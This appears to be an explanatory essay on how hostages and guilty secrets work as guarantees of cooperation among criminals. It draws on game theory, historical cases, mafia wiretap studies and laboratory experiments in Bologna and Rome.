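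The two hostages can differ in value, because each has to outweigh its own giver's temptation to cheat, and one partner may be tempted much more than the other. In the basic trust game, only the fence can run off with the money, so his hostage has to deter him from doing so. The burglar's hostage only has to deter him from keeping the fence's hostage, so it can be smaller if he doesn't value the fence's much. A rich partner may have to put up more money than a poor one, because the same sum means less to him.

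Returning the hostages is harder than exchanging them. Before the deal, the burglar would lose 2 by walking away, so a watch worth 1 to him was safe with him. After the split he has no deal left to lose, so if he cares only about money, he will keep anything of any value to him unless the fence still has something of his. If each holds the other's hostage, neither wants to be the first to return it. They could return the hostages in parts, but whoever has the last part has no reason to give it back. Partners who foresee this have a reason to stop one step earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each step before that, back to the first.

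A hostage is easier to get back if the holder wants to be rid of him. If a burglar is holding his fence's relative, someone has to feed and guard the captive, and a missing person may attract the police, so the burglar might be glad to send him home. The burglar could demand a ransom instead, but that would be dangerous if the fence were holding one of his relatives.

If a hostage is worth nothing to its holder, he may not bother to destroy it when he is cheated. Suppose a burglar holds a fence's photograph as a hostage, and the fence disappears with the money. Burning the photograph won't bring the money back, though the burglar may do it out of spite because it is easy. He may be less willing to harm a human hostage, which is a far more serious act.

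### Hostages in treaties and cocaine deals

Medieval Europeans used hostages to guarantee treaties, wartime commitments and financial deals. Adam Kosto emphasizes in *Hostages in the Middle Ages* (2012) that hostages were given rather than taken. The holder could in principle kill the hostage if the giver broke the agreement, but givers often broke their agreements and holders rarely killed anyone. If a ruler valued his son at 30 and the holder would kill the son only one time in twenty, the ruler's expected loss would be 1.5, too little to deter him from breaking the agreement for a gain of 2.

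Families had more to fear than execution. Another historian, Katherine Weikert, writes that holders sometimes starved or mutilated hostages, and that some hostages disappeared. Rulers may also have valued hostages as a political gesture, which would help explain why the practice lasted even though agreements often failed.

The British monarch and parliament still exchange hostages as a ceremony. When the monarch goes to open parliament, a member of parliament stays at Buckingham Palace until the monarch is safely back, as Campana describes in his RCMP article. Each side holds someone from the other, and both visits end on the same day, so neither has to return its hostage long before the other does.

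Cocaine traffickers have used relatives in much the same way. IrpiMedia reported in 2021, based on criminals' own accounts, that a trafficker from the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, let Mexican suppliers hold one of his brothers for eight days as collateral for a shipment worth 2 million euros. The Taipei Times reported in 2013 that, according to Italian media, a broker had negotiated the release of a Sicilian Mafia boss whom Colombian traffickers were holding after a deal went wrong. He may have been kidnapped after the deal failed rather than handed over in advance as a guarantee.

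Muscari (2023), in *Il carico sequestrato, l'ostaggio nelle mani dei serbi e la "guerra" sfiorata*, quotes a Bologna judge's order about an alleged deal in early 2020 to ship 300 kg of cocaine from Callao in Peru to Serbian buyers in Belgium. To prove that he was serious, the broker sent a cousin to stay with the buyers until the deal was complete. He had already paid a Brazilian group $450,000 to get the drugs out of the port, and he also demanded that a relative of one of its members stay in Belgium as a guarantee until the cargo reached international waters.

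Each hostage in this plan was to guarantee one leg of the journey, and the broker's cousin was at risk if either leg failed. The suppliers told the broker the cocaine was already at sea, but the authorities had seized it in port. He decided the Brazilian dockers had cheated him. With his cousin still in the buyers' hands, he demanded his money back and the head of whoever was responsible. Investigators allege that he then had armed men kidnap someone connected to the suppliers and sent photographs to the person who had guaranteed the shipment. Four months of negotiations ended in what the judge's order calls "declarations of war" between the groups, which stopped working together.

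The case can't show how often such guarantees work, because the order records allegations and deals that go well seldom reach a judge. But it does illustrate how badly they work when a deal runs into bad luck. The police had seized the cargo, somebody had lied about where it was, and the groups had nobody they all trusted to decide who should pay.

Holding hostages is also risky. Campana notes that mafiosi tend not to keep physical hostages where the police are effective. Instead they make sure they know where one another's relatives live.

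## Guilty secrets as hostages

Mafiosi who know where one another's relatives live usually know about one another's crimes too. Suppose a fence once burned down a warehouse for the insurance money, and his burglar partner can prove it. If the fence runs off with their takings, the burglar can tell the police about the fire. The fence would lose more from that than he would gain by cheating, so he has a reason to keep his promise. Compromising information is evidence of wrongdoing that would bring punishment if it reached the police or another enforcer, and informing means giving it to them.

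Gambetta's *Codes of the Underworld* has a chapter on this device, "Information as Hostage". It starts from Schelling's kidnapped prisoner, who has to give his kidnapper a damaging secret because he already knows of a crime he could report. Criminals more often worry about each other equally, so each gives the other something that could be used against him.

### What makes a secret binding

The secret binds the fence only if he has done something punishable, the burglar can prove it, and someone would punish him if the burglar told them.

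In Gambetta and Przepiorka's laboratory game, some known cheats cooperated with each other once each could have the other fined. The fine was 4, twice the gain from cheating. People other than the police can also do the punishing. Skull and Bones, a student society at Yale, makes new members disclose a highly embarrassing secret, and their friends and families would punish them if it got out.

A secret loses its value as a hostage when people no longer fear its exposure. Gambetta suggests in *Why is Italy Disproportionally Corrupt?* (2018) that homosexuality probably once created strong bonds of loyalty among politicians, who could have exposed one another. In many countries it can no longer do so because it is no longer a crime.

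A confession alone may not prove anything. The fence could deny it later, or confess to a fire he knows he can prove he didn't start. Documents are better evidence, and so is a partner who saw the crime. Schelling's prisoner with a clean past therefore has to commit his compromising act in front of the kidnapper.

When the police arrest the fence for arson, they are also punishing him for cheating a burglar, without knowing it and at the public's expense. Gambetta and Przepiorka call such enforcers "clueless" and count this as one of the device's main attractions, because the partners don't have to beat anyone up or ask a mafia to do it for them.

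The police could undermine the arrangement if they understood it. Campana points out in his RCMP article that a secret is compromising because the state penalizes the crime, so the state can also weaken the secret by offering plea bargains. If the fence could confess to the fire and testify against the burglar in return for a penalty of 1.5 instead of 4, the penalty would be smaller than his gain of 2 from cheating, and the secret would no longer deter him.

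Gambetta and Przepiorka argue that secrets are useless as hostages between people who are immune to punishment or who live under competing sets of rules, and that such people need hostages of another kind. This may be why cocaine traffickers have kept using relatives as hostages. An Italian state witness, Giacomo Lauro, testified in 1992 that Colombian suppliers used to send family members to Europe as guarantees, while their Calabrian partners sent people to Colombia. A Calabrian with proof of a Colombian supplier's crimes might have struggled to find anyone in Colombia who would act on it.

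### How secrets compare with relatives and cash

Evidence of a crime is easier to keep than a captive. It "does not need to be fed", as Gambetta puts it, and it is easy to move and hide, since it can exist only in a witness's memory. Evidence is also more plentiful, because a trafficker has only a few brothers to offer as hostages but has probably committed many crimes.

When the hostage is a guilty secret, the person who made the promise is also the one who would suffer for breaking it. A trafficker who hands over his cousin as a hostage might care less about the cousin than he pretends to, but he almost certainly cares about going to prison himself. A secret also makes punishment easier. A burglar who knows that his partner set a fire can tell the police, which is legal and doesn't require the burglar to hurt anyone himself.

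A burglar is less tempted by proof of a fence's arson than by a cash deposit, because he can't spend the proof. However, he can demand money for keeping quiet. Even a fence who has kept his promise would rather pay 3 than face a penalty of 4 because the burglar informed. A cash deposit creates the same danger of expropriation, but with a secret the burglar has to make a threat that the fence believes.

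The fence also can't get his secret back. A cousin who returns home is out of the holder's power, at least for the moment. The burglar can return a photograph of the fence setting the fire, but he can't prove that he kept no copy, and he can't erase his memory of what he saw. A fence who pays for silence today may get the same demand next year.

This permanence is useful for some promises. Once partners have split the money and returned each other's watches, nothing keeps them from talking to the police, but a secret binds its giver for as long as the crime remains punishable. Schelling's prisoner has to stay silent for the rest of his life, so a hostage he could take back on release would be useless to the kidnapper. A fence who only has to split the proceeds of one burglary would do better to offer a watch, because he needs to be bound for a week and a secret would leave him exposed for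 years.

### Old crimes, new crimes and shared crimes

A partner can learn of an old crime by accident or because the person who committed it tells him. Either way, the fence who burned the warehouse did it for other reasons, and the burglar's knowledge of it only adds the risk that he will misuse the secret or let it slip. The fence still faces the problem of going first.

People without a compromising past may commit a new crime to create the bond. Gambetta describes organized crime groups and insurgents that require this of recruits, and online child abuse rings that admitted newcomers only if they supplied new images, which incriminated them. He also quotes a milder case from a public research institution in Italy, where the head of a unit told a new researcher that brilliant work would not make his career. To win promotion, the head had collected a "thick dossier" of discreditable facts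 about himself, which left him open to blackmail and so guaranteed his loyalty to those who appointed him.

Partners who commit a crime together become witnesses against each other during the act, so they don't need to exchange anything and neither has to go first. Gambetta and Przepiorka think this explains much petty wrongdoing, such as workers who punch each other's time cards or teenagers who smoke cannabis together. After the first time, they can keep doing it, knowing that neither will tell. They also cite research by Varese and two colleagues on Chinese businessmen who visit prostitutes together. Each could tell the other's wife, and prostitution is illegal in China.

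Informing on a shared crime, however, also exposes the informer. A burglar whose fence has cheated him is left with a payoff of -1. If he tells the police about the old warehouse fire, his payoff is still -1, as long as the fence has no evidence against him. If he tells them about a burglary they committed together, and the courts give each of them a penalty of 4, his payoff falls to -5. After his partners excluded him from a cartel, one Italian businessman typed an anonymous letter denouncing them. The police traced his typewriter, and prosecutors indicted him along with the rest.

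If the burglar and the fence each know about an old crime of the other's, informing on the fence is dangerous for the burglar only if the fence retaliates, which he would probably have the chance to do. Gambetta notes that Italian prosecutors tell suspects fairly early that they are under investigation, and may offer a lighter sentence in return for evidence against others.

The informer's own risk of punishment protects honest partners as well as cheats. If the burglar can report the old fire at no risk to himself, he can credibly threaten a fence who has not cheated him and demand money. He could not so easily threaten to reveal a burglary that would send them both to prison, but this also means that a fence who plans to cheat has less to fear from him.

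A shared crime also comes too late to secure some promises. It can help ensure that the partners split the money and keep quiet afterwards, but it can't reassure a bank cashier who is wondering whether to approach a colleague about a fraud. Until they have committed a crime together, the colleague can go straight to the manager, so the cashier needs to know something incriminating about the colleague already.

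### When the secret may come out anyway

A secret is a weaker hostage if the police might discover it without help. Suppose they will find out about the warehouse fire with probability q even if the burglar never mentions it. The fence then faces an expected penalty of 4q even if he doesn't cheat, so the burglar's informing adds only 4(1 - q).

If the burglar always informs on a fence who cheats, the fence gets 8.5 - 4 = 4.5 by cheating, whatever the value of q. If he doesn't cheat, he gets 6.5 - 4q on average.

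| Chance the secret comes out anyway | Expected penalty added by informing | Fence's average payoff if he keeps faith | Fence's payoff if he cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 3 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 75% | 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

At 50% the fence has no reason to prefer honesty, and above that he does better by cheating. In general, the secret keeps him honest only if (1 - q) times the penalty exceeds T - R. A more serious secret can therefore keep him honest at a higher risk of discovery. If the penalty for the fire were 20, he would stay honest until q reached 90%.

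The fence risks discovery for an old crime whether or not he deals with the burglar, so that risk doesn't deter him from the deal. But he could avoid the risk from a new crime by not committing it. He would gain 2 from a successful deal and lose, on average, the penalty times q, the chance of discovery. If the penalty is 20, he will commit the crime only if q is below 10%, although the resulting secret would bind him even if q were much higher. People with a guilty past therefore have an advantage over recruits without one.

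The timing of an arrest also matters. If the police arrest the fence for the fire before he has split the money, the burglar has nothing left to threaten him with, but if they arrest him years later, the threat will already have deterred him from cheating. The fence's belief about q matters more than its true value, since he decides whether to cheat before he knows whether the police will find out.

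Noel Biderman, the chief executive of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, used the mutual risk of exposure as a selling point. He said in 2010 that a discreet affair depended on mutually assured destruction, and that "you need someone who's taking the same level of risk as you". Hackers later published subscribers' personal details, which Gambetta and Przepiorka say often had catastrophic consequences. A man whose wife had found his name in the data had much less to fear from a lover who threatened to tell her.

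Some secrets kept their value after the hack. A name on a subscriber list doesn't prove an affair, so a lover with letters or photographs could still do some damage. But two people who trusted each other to keep quiet had also, perhaps without thinking about it, trusted a company to keep its database safe, and q rises with each additional party that holds the evidence.

The same reasoning applies to human hostages. Buscetta, the Mafia state witness, lost eight relatives during the Mafia war of the early 1980s, including two sons and a brother, although they had no role in the Mafia. Campana reports that the killers murdered more of his relatives after he defected. His relatives were hostages in the sense that his associates could find and kill them, but by killing some before he defected, his enemies lost part of their hold on him.

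### Police who wait for an informer

The analysis so far assumes that the police always punish the fence if the burglar informs on him. In practice they may ignore the burglar, lack evidence or take a bribe. Suppose they punish the fence with probability r if the burglar informs and q if he doesn't. Informing then raises the fence's expected penalty by r - q times the penalty, so the burglar's hold over him depends on how much informing raises the chance of punishment.

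The table uses invented probabilities to show how three kinds of police force would affect a secret with a penalty of 4.

| Police and courts | Chance of punishment if nobody informs | Chance of punishment if the partner informs | Expected penalty added by informing | Does the secret outweigh a gain of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find little and often ignore tips | 5% | 30% | 1 | No |
| Find most crimes themselves | 70% | 95% | 1 | No |
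| Find little but act on tips | 5% | 95% | 3.6 | Yes |

Lazy or corrupt police are therefore of limited use to criminal partners, because they rarely catch anyone but also fail to punish cheats whose partners report them. Gambetta and Przepiorka conclude that the best system for such partners is poor at pursuing offenders but good at punishing those who are reported. They suggest that governments and an investigating press look for offenses instead of waiting for reports, and that governments avoid making many more rules than they can enforce. They don't recommend punishing less, because that would defeat the purpose of having laws.

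Gambetta thinks Italy comes close to the criminal's ideal, and that this might explain its corruption. In 2000, the political scientist Daniel Treisman compared countries and found that Italy had more corruption than any other after allowing for wealth, education, press freedom and other likely causes. Mafias probably account for some of the corruption in the south, but large corruption networks have also operated in Milan and Venice, apparently without anyone to enforce their deals.

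In Gambetta's account, Italy has so many obscure laws that hardly anyone can obey them all. People know about their landlord's unpaid taxes or their neighbor's illegal extension without looking. The courts are overloaded, so prosecutors seldom look for offenses that aren't serious or violent. But prosecutors are largely independent and hard to bribe, and the law requires them to investigate when someone reports a crime. Even an anonymous message, which they can't use as evidence in court, can start an investigation. In a town near Florence, graffiti on a nursery wall led the police to investigate, and prosecutors charged three civil servants with corruption.

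Gambetta suggests that guilty secrets may also support lawful business. Italian civil courts are very slow, so a supplier may prefer a customer whose misdeeds he knows about over a stranger he would have to sue. The economist Juan Dubra gives the example of someone who wants to buy a car now and pay later. The seller might safely hand over the car if he could have the buyer jailed for a past crime.

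But Dubra doubted that the theory explained Italy. Uruguay has about 20,000 laws and more lawyers per person than Italy, yet it is less corrupt and also poorer. This comparison mainly concerns how many guilty secrets a country produces. The theory also depends on how often prosecutors act without a tip and how reliably they act on one, and Dubra gave no similar figures for either in Uruguay.

Gambetta also proposed a test. If secrets support many Italian deals and some of those deals fail, trials should begin with somebody informing more often in Italy than in other countries. But he expects partners to carry out their threats only rarely, since the threats work, so a low number of informers would not clearly count against his explanation. He called the explanation a conjecture and did not test it empirically.

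A national survey of American adolescents offers somewhat better evidence. Gambetta and Jennifer Flashman used it to show that teenagers who broke rules tended to befriend others who did. This tendency was stronger for more secret activities and for more harshly punished ones, as one would expect if friends needed a hold over each other. But people with a dangerous habit have other reasons to prefer friends who share it, such as not having to hide it from them.

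### Wiretaps from Naples and Rome

In the study that found more cooperation between kin, Campana and Varese also tested this idea on people with much more to lose, in a Camorra clan and a Russian mafia group. The clan had branches in Scotland and the Netherlands, and the Russian group had moved from Moscow to Rome in the 1990s. Italian police had tapped both groups' phones for months, and the researchers had permission to use the transcripts prepared for the courts.

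They recorded who was in contact with whom and how often, what the conversations were about, and which members were related. There were 1,370 contacts in the Camorra clan and 295 in the Russian group. Campana's RCMP article gives 51 members for the clan and 22 for the Russians, but an Oxford University press release, *Discussing violence creates trust among gang members*, gives seven and 19, perhaps because it counts only some of the people on the calls.

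Campana and Varese turned the data into grids, with every member listed along both the top and the side. In one grid, each cell held the number of contacts between two members. Others recorded whether the pair had shared information about violent acts, whether they had family ties, and whether they did the same kind of work. The researchers then used a form of regression to estimate how well each of these factors predicted contact, holding the others constant.

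Ordinary significance tests would be misleading here because they assume that the pairs are independent. A talkative boss appears in dozens of pairs and raises the number of contacts in all of them. The researchers therefore shuffled the members' names at random thousands of times and repeated the calculation each time. If the real link between violence and contact is stronger than almost all the links in the shuffled data, it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

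Pairs who had shared information about violence were in contact more often in both groups. The researchers, whom Henry Farrell quotes in the Washington Monthly, describe the effect as "fairly strong" and greater than that of kinship, even in the Camorra clan. In the clan, pairs had more contact when both were close relatives of the boss, and in the Russian group extended family ties also seemed to matter.

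The researchers sorted conversations into four tasks to check whether violence predicted contact only because violent men have to plan violence together. The tasks were managing the group, acquiring resources, providing protection and investing money. Those who had shared information about violence also cooperated more on tasks for which violence was unnecessary, such as obtaining clean bank accounts, or even harmful, such as laundering money in a new territory.

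The clan's boss, Augusto La Torre, also seems to have understood the principle. eastwest's *Shared violence keeps the peace* recounts that when he decided to kill a low-level drug dealer, he assembled eight of his men and had them all shoot at once. Each had to fire at least one shot, although the killing didn't require it. The writer Roberto Saviano saw this as savagery, but Campana and Varese think it made each man a hostage to the others, since any of them could now be a witness against the rest.

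### Do the wiretaps show that secrets bind?

The study measured cooperation by how often people were in contact, but people also call each other to argue, give orders or chase debts. Partners who work well together may need few calls. The measure may also understate cooperation between relatives, because brothers who eat together every Sunday can settle their business at the table, where the police can't hear them.

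A more serious problem is that the data on contacts and on violence come from the same phone calls. Suppose violence comes up in 2% of conversations, regardless of who is talking. A pair who speak five times then have about a 10% chance of being recorded as sharing information about it, and a pair who speak 50 times have about a 64% chance. Shared information about violence would predict contact even if secrets didn't bind anyone. Random shuffling can't solve this, because it tests whether a link could have arisen by chance, and pairs who speak more often really would be recorded discussing violence more often.

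Trust may also come before the sharing of secrets. A boss would sensibly discuss a murder only with associates he already trusted, and would give the same people access to his bank accounts. The finding about nonviolent tasks makes it less likely that the pairs were in contact only to plan attacks, but it fits the explanation that trust came first just as well. Following pairs over time would provide better evidence, by showing whether they worked together more after one learned about the other's crimes.

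Even if sharing a secret increases cooperation, the secret might not be acting as a hostage. Criminals worry that a new associate is an undercover officer, and someone who fires at a drug dealer has given fairly good evidence that he isn't. La Torre's eight men may have proved their loyalty, felt closer to each other afterwards or been afraid of him. The hostage theory makes the more specific prediction that a secret binds people less if they think the police already know it. The study didn't test this.

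The wiretaps do show how much a hostage's effect depends on belief. Whenever members described a violent act on a tapped phone, the police learned about it without anyone informing, so the secret had already lost much of its value as a hostage. But the members didn't know this, so if they were relying on one another's guilt to keep them honest, it could go on working until the arrests.

Such data cover only groups that the police chose to investigate, and two groups are a small sample. Partners who fell out before the police noticed them left no transcripts, and neither did groups careful enough to stay off the phone. The police also listen to the members they think matter, so conversations between minor members may be missing. Berlusconi (2013), who studied how law enforcement data affect descriptions of criminal networks, links missing information to the rules researchers use to decide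 who belongs to a network.

The study is still some of the best available evidence from real criminals. Knowledge of violence predicted contact better than blood ties did, which fits the theory, though the result could easily have been the reverse in a clan built around a family. Stronger evidence is needed to show that the men stayed loyal because they feared what the others could tell the police.

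## Whether a betrayed partner would really inform

La Torre's gunmen had reason to fear one another's testimony only if one of them might really have gone to the police. Informing gains a betrayed partner little. If the fence runs off with the money, the burglar can't get it back by reporting the warehouse fire, and doing so may take up his time and invite awkward questions about his own affairs. In Gambetta and Przepiorka's laboratory game, a player had to pay 0.5 to have a cheat fined 4. The cheated burglar would then end up with -1 if he kept quiet and -1.5 if he informed, so if he cares only about money, he will keep quiet. The fence therefore has nothing to fear from cheating, and the burglar stays out of the deal, just as he would if he knew nothing about the fire.

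Some hostages work even if the betrayed partner would not retaliate. In Raub's simple game, a fence who cheats automatically loses what he put up, as he would with money in escrow. A secret harms the fence only if the burglar decides to reveal it, after the burglar has already been cheated and when revealing it would harm him too.

### Threats that fail when the time comes

Game theorists have two standards for judging such a threat. The weaker one is Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no player can do better by changing only his own. Suppose the burglar plans to hand over the goods and to inform if the fence cheats, and the fence plans to split the money. The fence would get 4.5 instead of 6.5 by cheating, so he has no reason to change his plan. Neither does the burglar, because his threat does him no harm as long as he never has to carry it out.

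The stricter standard is subgame perfection, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965. It requires each player's plan to be his best choice from every point the game could reach, including points it would reach only if somebody made a mistake. The burglar's plan fails this test because, if the fence did cheat, the burglar would save 0.5 by dropping the plan.

An economist who posted reading notes on Williamson's 1983 paper rejected its argument because a hostage's holder will destroy or return it according to which benefits him, and thought that settled the matter. This is a little harsh on Williamson's main example, since a producer whose buyer cancels benefits from keeping a deposit of 12. The objection is stronger against hostages that are worthless to their holder, like the unwanted princess or the fence's photograph.

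In *The Hostage Problem*, the economist David Friedman gives an example from a civil war in medieval England. King Stephen held the young William Marshal hostage for the good behavior of William's father, John, who then double-crossed Stephen. Stephen had come to like the boy and had nothing to gain by killing him. Friedman argues that John might have been less willing to break his word if Stephen had been the sort of man who would have killed the boy anyway.

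Slantchev (2014) shows in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, that a threat is credible if the person making it would rather carry it out than not. It doesn't have to hurt the other side more, as people often assume. A burglar who cares only about money won't inform on the fence, even though informing would hurt the fence eight times as much as it would hurt him. If he preferred informing to silence, he would inform even if it hurt him more than the fence.

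### The venture game with a penalty

Gambetta and Przepiorka found the same weakness in their own theory. In their venture game, two players do a job together and a coin toss decides who guards the loot. They had added a last stage in which two players who knew of each other's past cheating could each have the other fined. Each could choose yes, no, or "no unless my partner chooses yes". If both made the conditional choice, neither was fined, but if one made it and the other chose yes, both were fined.

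With this stage, each player has 128 possible complete plans. The researchers used software to find 269 Nash equilibria, and in 265 of them at least one player stays out. In the other four, both players go in, both would share the loot, and each has the other fined if and only if the other cheats. One of the four uses fixed plans, and the other three involve some random choice about whether to punish.

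These four equilibria depend on the threat to inform. A player who intends to share expects 6.5. If he intends to run off with the loot, half the time he wins the coin toss and gets 8.5 - 4 = 4.5 after the fine. The other half of the time, his partner shares and he gets 6.5, so he averages 5.5. But if his partner would not spend 0.5 to have him fined, he averages 7.5 and does better by cheating. None of the four equilibria is subgame perfect, because a victim who cares only about money would not spend the 0.5.

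One of Gambetta and Przepiorka's two replies was that players may settle on cooperation anyway, because only one fixed-plan equilibrium has both of them going in. That makes it a focal point, Schelling's term for a solution that people expect one another to choose because it stands out. This could explain how two strangers arrive at the same plan, but it does less to reassure a player about what his partner will do after being cheated, when the shared plan has already failed.

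### How many partners must want revenge

Their other reply was that some people would pay for revenge. Suppose that a proportion v of potential partners are vengeful, meaning that they will pay to have a cheat fined, and that nobody can tell who they are. A player guarding the loot gets 6.5 by sharing it and 8.5 - 4v on average by running off with it. Sharing is therefore better if v is above 0.5, even for players who would never take revenge themselves.

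A more serious secret lowers the threshold. Since v times the penalty must exceed T - R, one vengeful partner in ten would be just enough if the penalty were 20 instead of 4. A burglar who knows about a murder can therefore be a serious threat even if he would probably never report it.

The threshold is higher when the secret might come out anyway, because informing then adds less to the expected penalty. If q is again the chance of that happening, v(1 - q) times the penalty must exceed T - R.

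| Chance the secret comes out anyway | Vengeful partners needed, penalty of 4 | Vengeful partners needed, penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than 50% | More than 10% |
| 25% | More than 67% | More than 13% |
| 40% | More than 83% | More than 17% |
| 50% | Impossible | More than 20% |
| 75% | Impossible | More than 40% |

This assumes that the police always act on a report. If they sometimes ignore one, the threshold is higher still.

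To explain why a victim would pay for revenge, Gambetta and Przepiorka drew on a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike large gaps between their own payoff and someone else's. A cheat who runs off with the loot has 8.5 and his victim has -1, a gap of 9.5. If the victim spends 0.5 to fine the cheat, the cheat has 4.5 and the victim has -1.5, a gap of 6. Paying 0.5 to narrow the gap by 3.5 is worth it to the victim if each unit of the gap bothers him more than losing about 0.14 units of his own payoff would.

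This calculation changes if the cheat can retaliate. Suppose he chooses "no unless my partner chooses yes", and retaliating also costs him 0.5. If the victim has him fined, each loses 4.5 and the gap between them is still 9.5. A victim who dislikes inequality would then pay without reducing it, so only someone who wanted the cheat to suffer at almost any price would have him fined.

Anger can also lead people to punish a partner who has not betrayed them. Gambetta and Przepiorka describe "resentful" players, who would fine a known cheat for his past behavior even if he treated them well. A known cheat who does not cheat again gets 2.5 with a resentful partner and 6.5 with any other. If more than half of partners are resentful, he does better to stay out and take 4.5.

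Deterrence can also fail when a minority of partners would inform on a fence who kept faith. Suppose that 70% of partners would inform on a fence who cheated, and 30% would inform on him even if he didn't. If the penalty is 4, he averages 6.5 - 1.2 = 5.3 by keeping faith and 8.5 - 2.8 = 5.7 by cheating, so he cheats. To deter him, cheating must raise his chance of being informed on by more than 50 percentage points.

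### Doves and hawks in Bologna

Gambetta and Przepiorka tested the theory on 186 students at the University of Bologna, who met a new, randomly chosen partner in every round. The students first played eight rounds of the plain venture game. The computer then labeled them "hawks" if they had chosen to run off with the loot at least three times and "doves" otherwise, which made 94 hawks and 92 doves. The students didn't know the labels were coming, so they had no reason to behave well to earn a good one. Hawks chose to run off in about 63% of these rounds and doves in about 7%. Some doves earned the label mainly by staying out.

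The hawk label served as a guilty secret. In the next nine rounds, the computer showed each student's label to their partner. In the final nine, each student decided whether to show it. One group of students played both parts without penalties and another played both with them, which made four conditions. With penalties, if both partners went in, a partner who had seen a hawk's label could pay 0.5 euros to have him fined 4 euros. Doves could not be fined.

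The table covers meetings in which the players could see each other's labels. The percentages follow from the regression coefficients in Gambetta and Przepiorka's supplement to the study.

| Condition | Doves who would share with a dove | Hawks who would share with a hawk | Hawks who would run off on a hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels shown automatically, no penalty | 63% | 23% | 59% |
| Labels shown by choice, no penalty | 63% | 10% | 77% |
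| Labels shown automatically, penalty | 79% | 39% | 34% |
| Labels shown by choice, penalty | 75% | 67% | 17% |

Penalties made hawks more cooperative with each other. When the hawks had chosen to show their labels, they cooperated about as much as doves did, with no statistically significant difference. Without penalties, most hawks tried to rob one another, which is evidence against another explanation Gambetta and Przepiorka considered, that hawks felt loyal to fellow hawks.

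However, the researchers had also expected hawks to show their labels more often when penalties were possible, because doing so would make them trustworthy. Instead, hawks showed their labels about 44% of the time without penalties and 22% with them, while doves showed theirs about 84% of the time in both cases. Gambetta and Przepiorka concluded that most of their hawks were unsophisticated opportunists and that only a few had grasped the advantage of being vulnerable. But hiding a label protected a student from a fine, so a hawk who intended to go on cheating had a good reason to hide it, even though nearly all the other students assumed that anyone who hid a label was a hawk.

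When hawks could choose whether to show their labels, cooperation between those who showed them rose from 10% without the threat of a fine to 67% with it. But the hawks who volunteered under the threat probably differed from those who volunteered without it, so some of the increase may have come from cheats choosing not to show their labels. When hawks had no choice about showing their labels, cooperation rose from 23% to 39%. This much smaller increase is better evidence that the threat itself affected behavior, though a third of hawks still chose to run off.

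The 67% also comes from very few decisions. Few hawks showed their labels, so two who had done so rarely met. The published coefficients and standard errors are consistent with only 12 decisions, of which eight were to share, two to run off and two to stay out. With so little data, the researchers would have struggled to detect even a fairly large difference between hawks and doves.

If people who offer evidence against themselves tend to keep their promises, a burglar choosing a partner should deal with them, just as he would with a fence who hands over his passport. He might not care why they are more reliable, but the reason matters for the theory, because a secret that only identifies honest people would not restrain a dishonest one.

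Hawks' behavior toward doves suggests that they took the threat seriously. When labels appeared automatically, penalties cut the share of hawks who would run off on a dove from 57% to 14%, mostly because the share who stayed out rose from 7% to 55%. They may have feared resentful doves, or doves who would rob them without being punished. Doves chose to run off in 24% of their meetings with known hawks when penalties were possible, compared with 14% when they weren't.

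### Cartel members who report themselves

The Bologna students could punish a cheat at little loss to themselves, but someone who informs on a crime he took part in is usually punished too. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2015), in *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence*, studied this situation with 256 students in Rome, who played the managers of competing firms. In each period, two firms could discuss prices, which made them an illegal cartel, and then each set its price privately. If both charged the competitive price of 3, each earned 100 points, and if both charged the best joint price of 9, each earned 180. A firm that undercut a partner charging 9 could earn 296 and leave the partner with 20. The same two firms had an 85% chance of meeting again in the next period.

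After seeing the prices, a cheated player could report the cartel to the competition authority. Unless the rules included leniency, which reduces the punishment of those who report themselves, both members then paid the full fine. A player who cared only about money in that period would never have reported without leniency, but some did.

| Fine for each member | Chance that the authority finds the cartel itself | Cheated players who reported it |
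|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 19.7% (12 of 61) |
| 1,000 | 2% | 2.7% (1 of 37) |
| 1,000 | 0 | 12.5% (8 of 64) |

A cheated player lost at most 160 points, so even at the lower fine, players who reported the cheat gave up more to punish him than he had taken from them. Fewer players reported when the fine was 1,000. A heavier punishment for a shared crime therefore strengthens the partners' hold over each other by making a report more frightening, but weakens it by making a report less likely.

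At these rates, the threat of a report alone would usually not have deterred cheating. Undercutting the best joint price gained a player up to 116 points in that period. A 20% chance of a fine of 200 costs 40 on average, and a 2.7% chance of a fine of 1,000 costs 27. The 12.5% chance of a fine of 1,000 costs 125, slightly more than the maximum gain, but that rate comes from only eight reports.

The option to report still seems to have encouraged cartels. When the fine was 200 and the authority found 10% of cartels by itself, players tried to form one 59% of the time, compared with 31.8% in an otherwise identical version where nobody could report. Bigoni and colleagues think players saw reporting as a costly but credible punishment that helped deter partners from cheating. This would make sense if players overestimated how often victims reported, or if they expected a cheater to face a price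 war as well.

This may have been anger or calculation. A calculating player might have a reason to report because a fine, once triggered, falls on both members. If each expects the other to report after any cheating, neither loses by reporting too, since he will pay the fine anyway. Such a threat can be subgame perfect, although reporting never leaves a player better off in that period and leaves him worse off if the other keeps quiet. The argument doesn't work in the venture game, where punishing costs an extra 0.5 whatever the partner does.

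An earlier paper on the same cartel game suggests that cheated players report out of anger. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) added a version in which players met a new partner every period and could gain nothing later by disciplining the old one. Cheated players reported 32.4% of the time in that version, compared with 19.7% when partners might meet again. Perhaps some players in lasting partnerships took their revenge through a price war instead.

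These rates are below the 50% that Gambetta and Przepiorka's calculation requires, but the two games aren't equivalent. Cartel players paid as much to punish someone as that person lost, while the Bologna students paid an eighth as much, so more of the students might have been willing to punish. It also isn't obvious how either figure would carry over to real criminals. A fine of 200 points was worth 1 euro, and a cheated player had lost at most 80 cents. A robber whose partner has taken his share of a large haul would be much angrier, but he would also risk prison by talking.

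### Reputation and future deals

A burglar might inform on one fence to frighten the next. If informing lowers his payoff by 0.5 and a successful deal is worth 2 more than staying out, informing is worthwhile when it raises his chance of one later deal by more than 25 percentage points. For a shared crime, informing also brings him a penalty of 4, so it would have to gain him more than two later deals.

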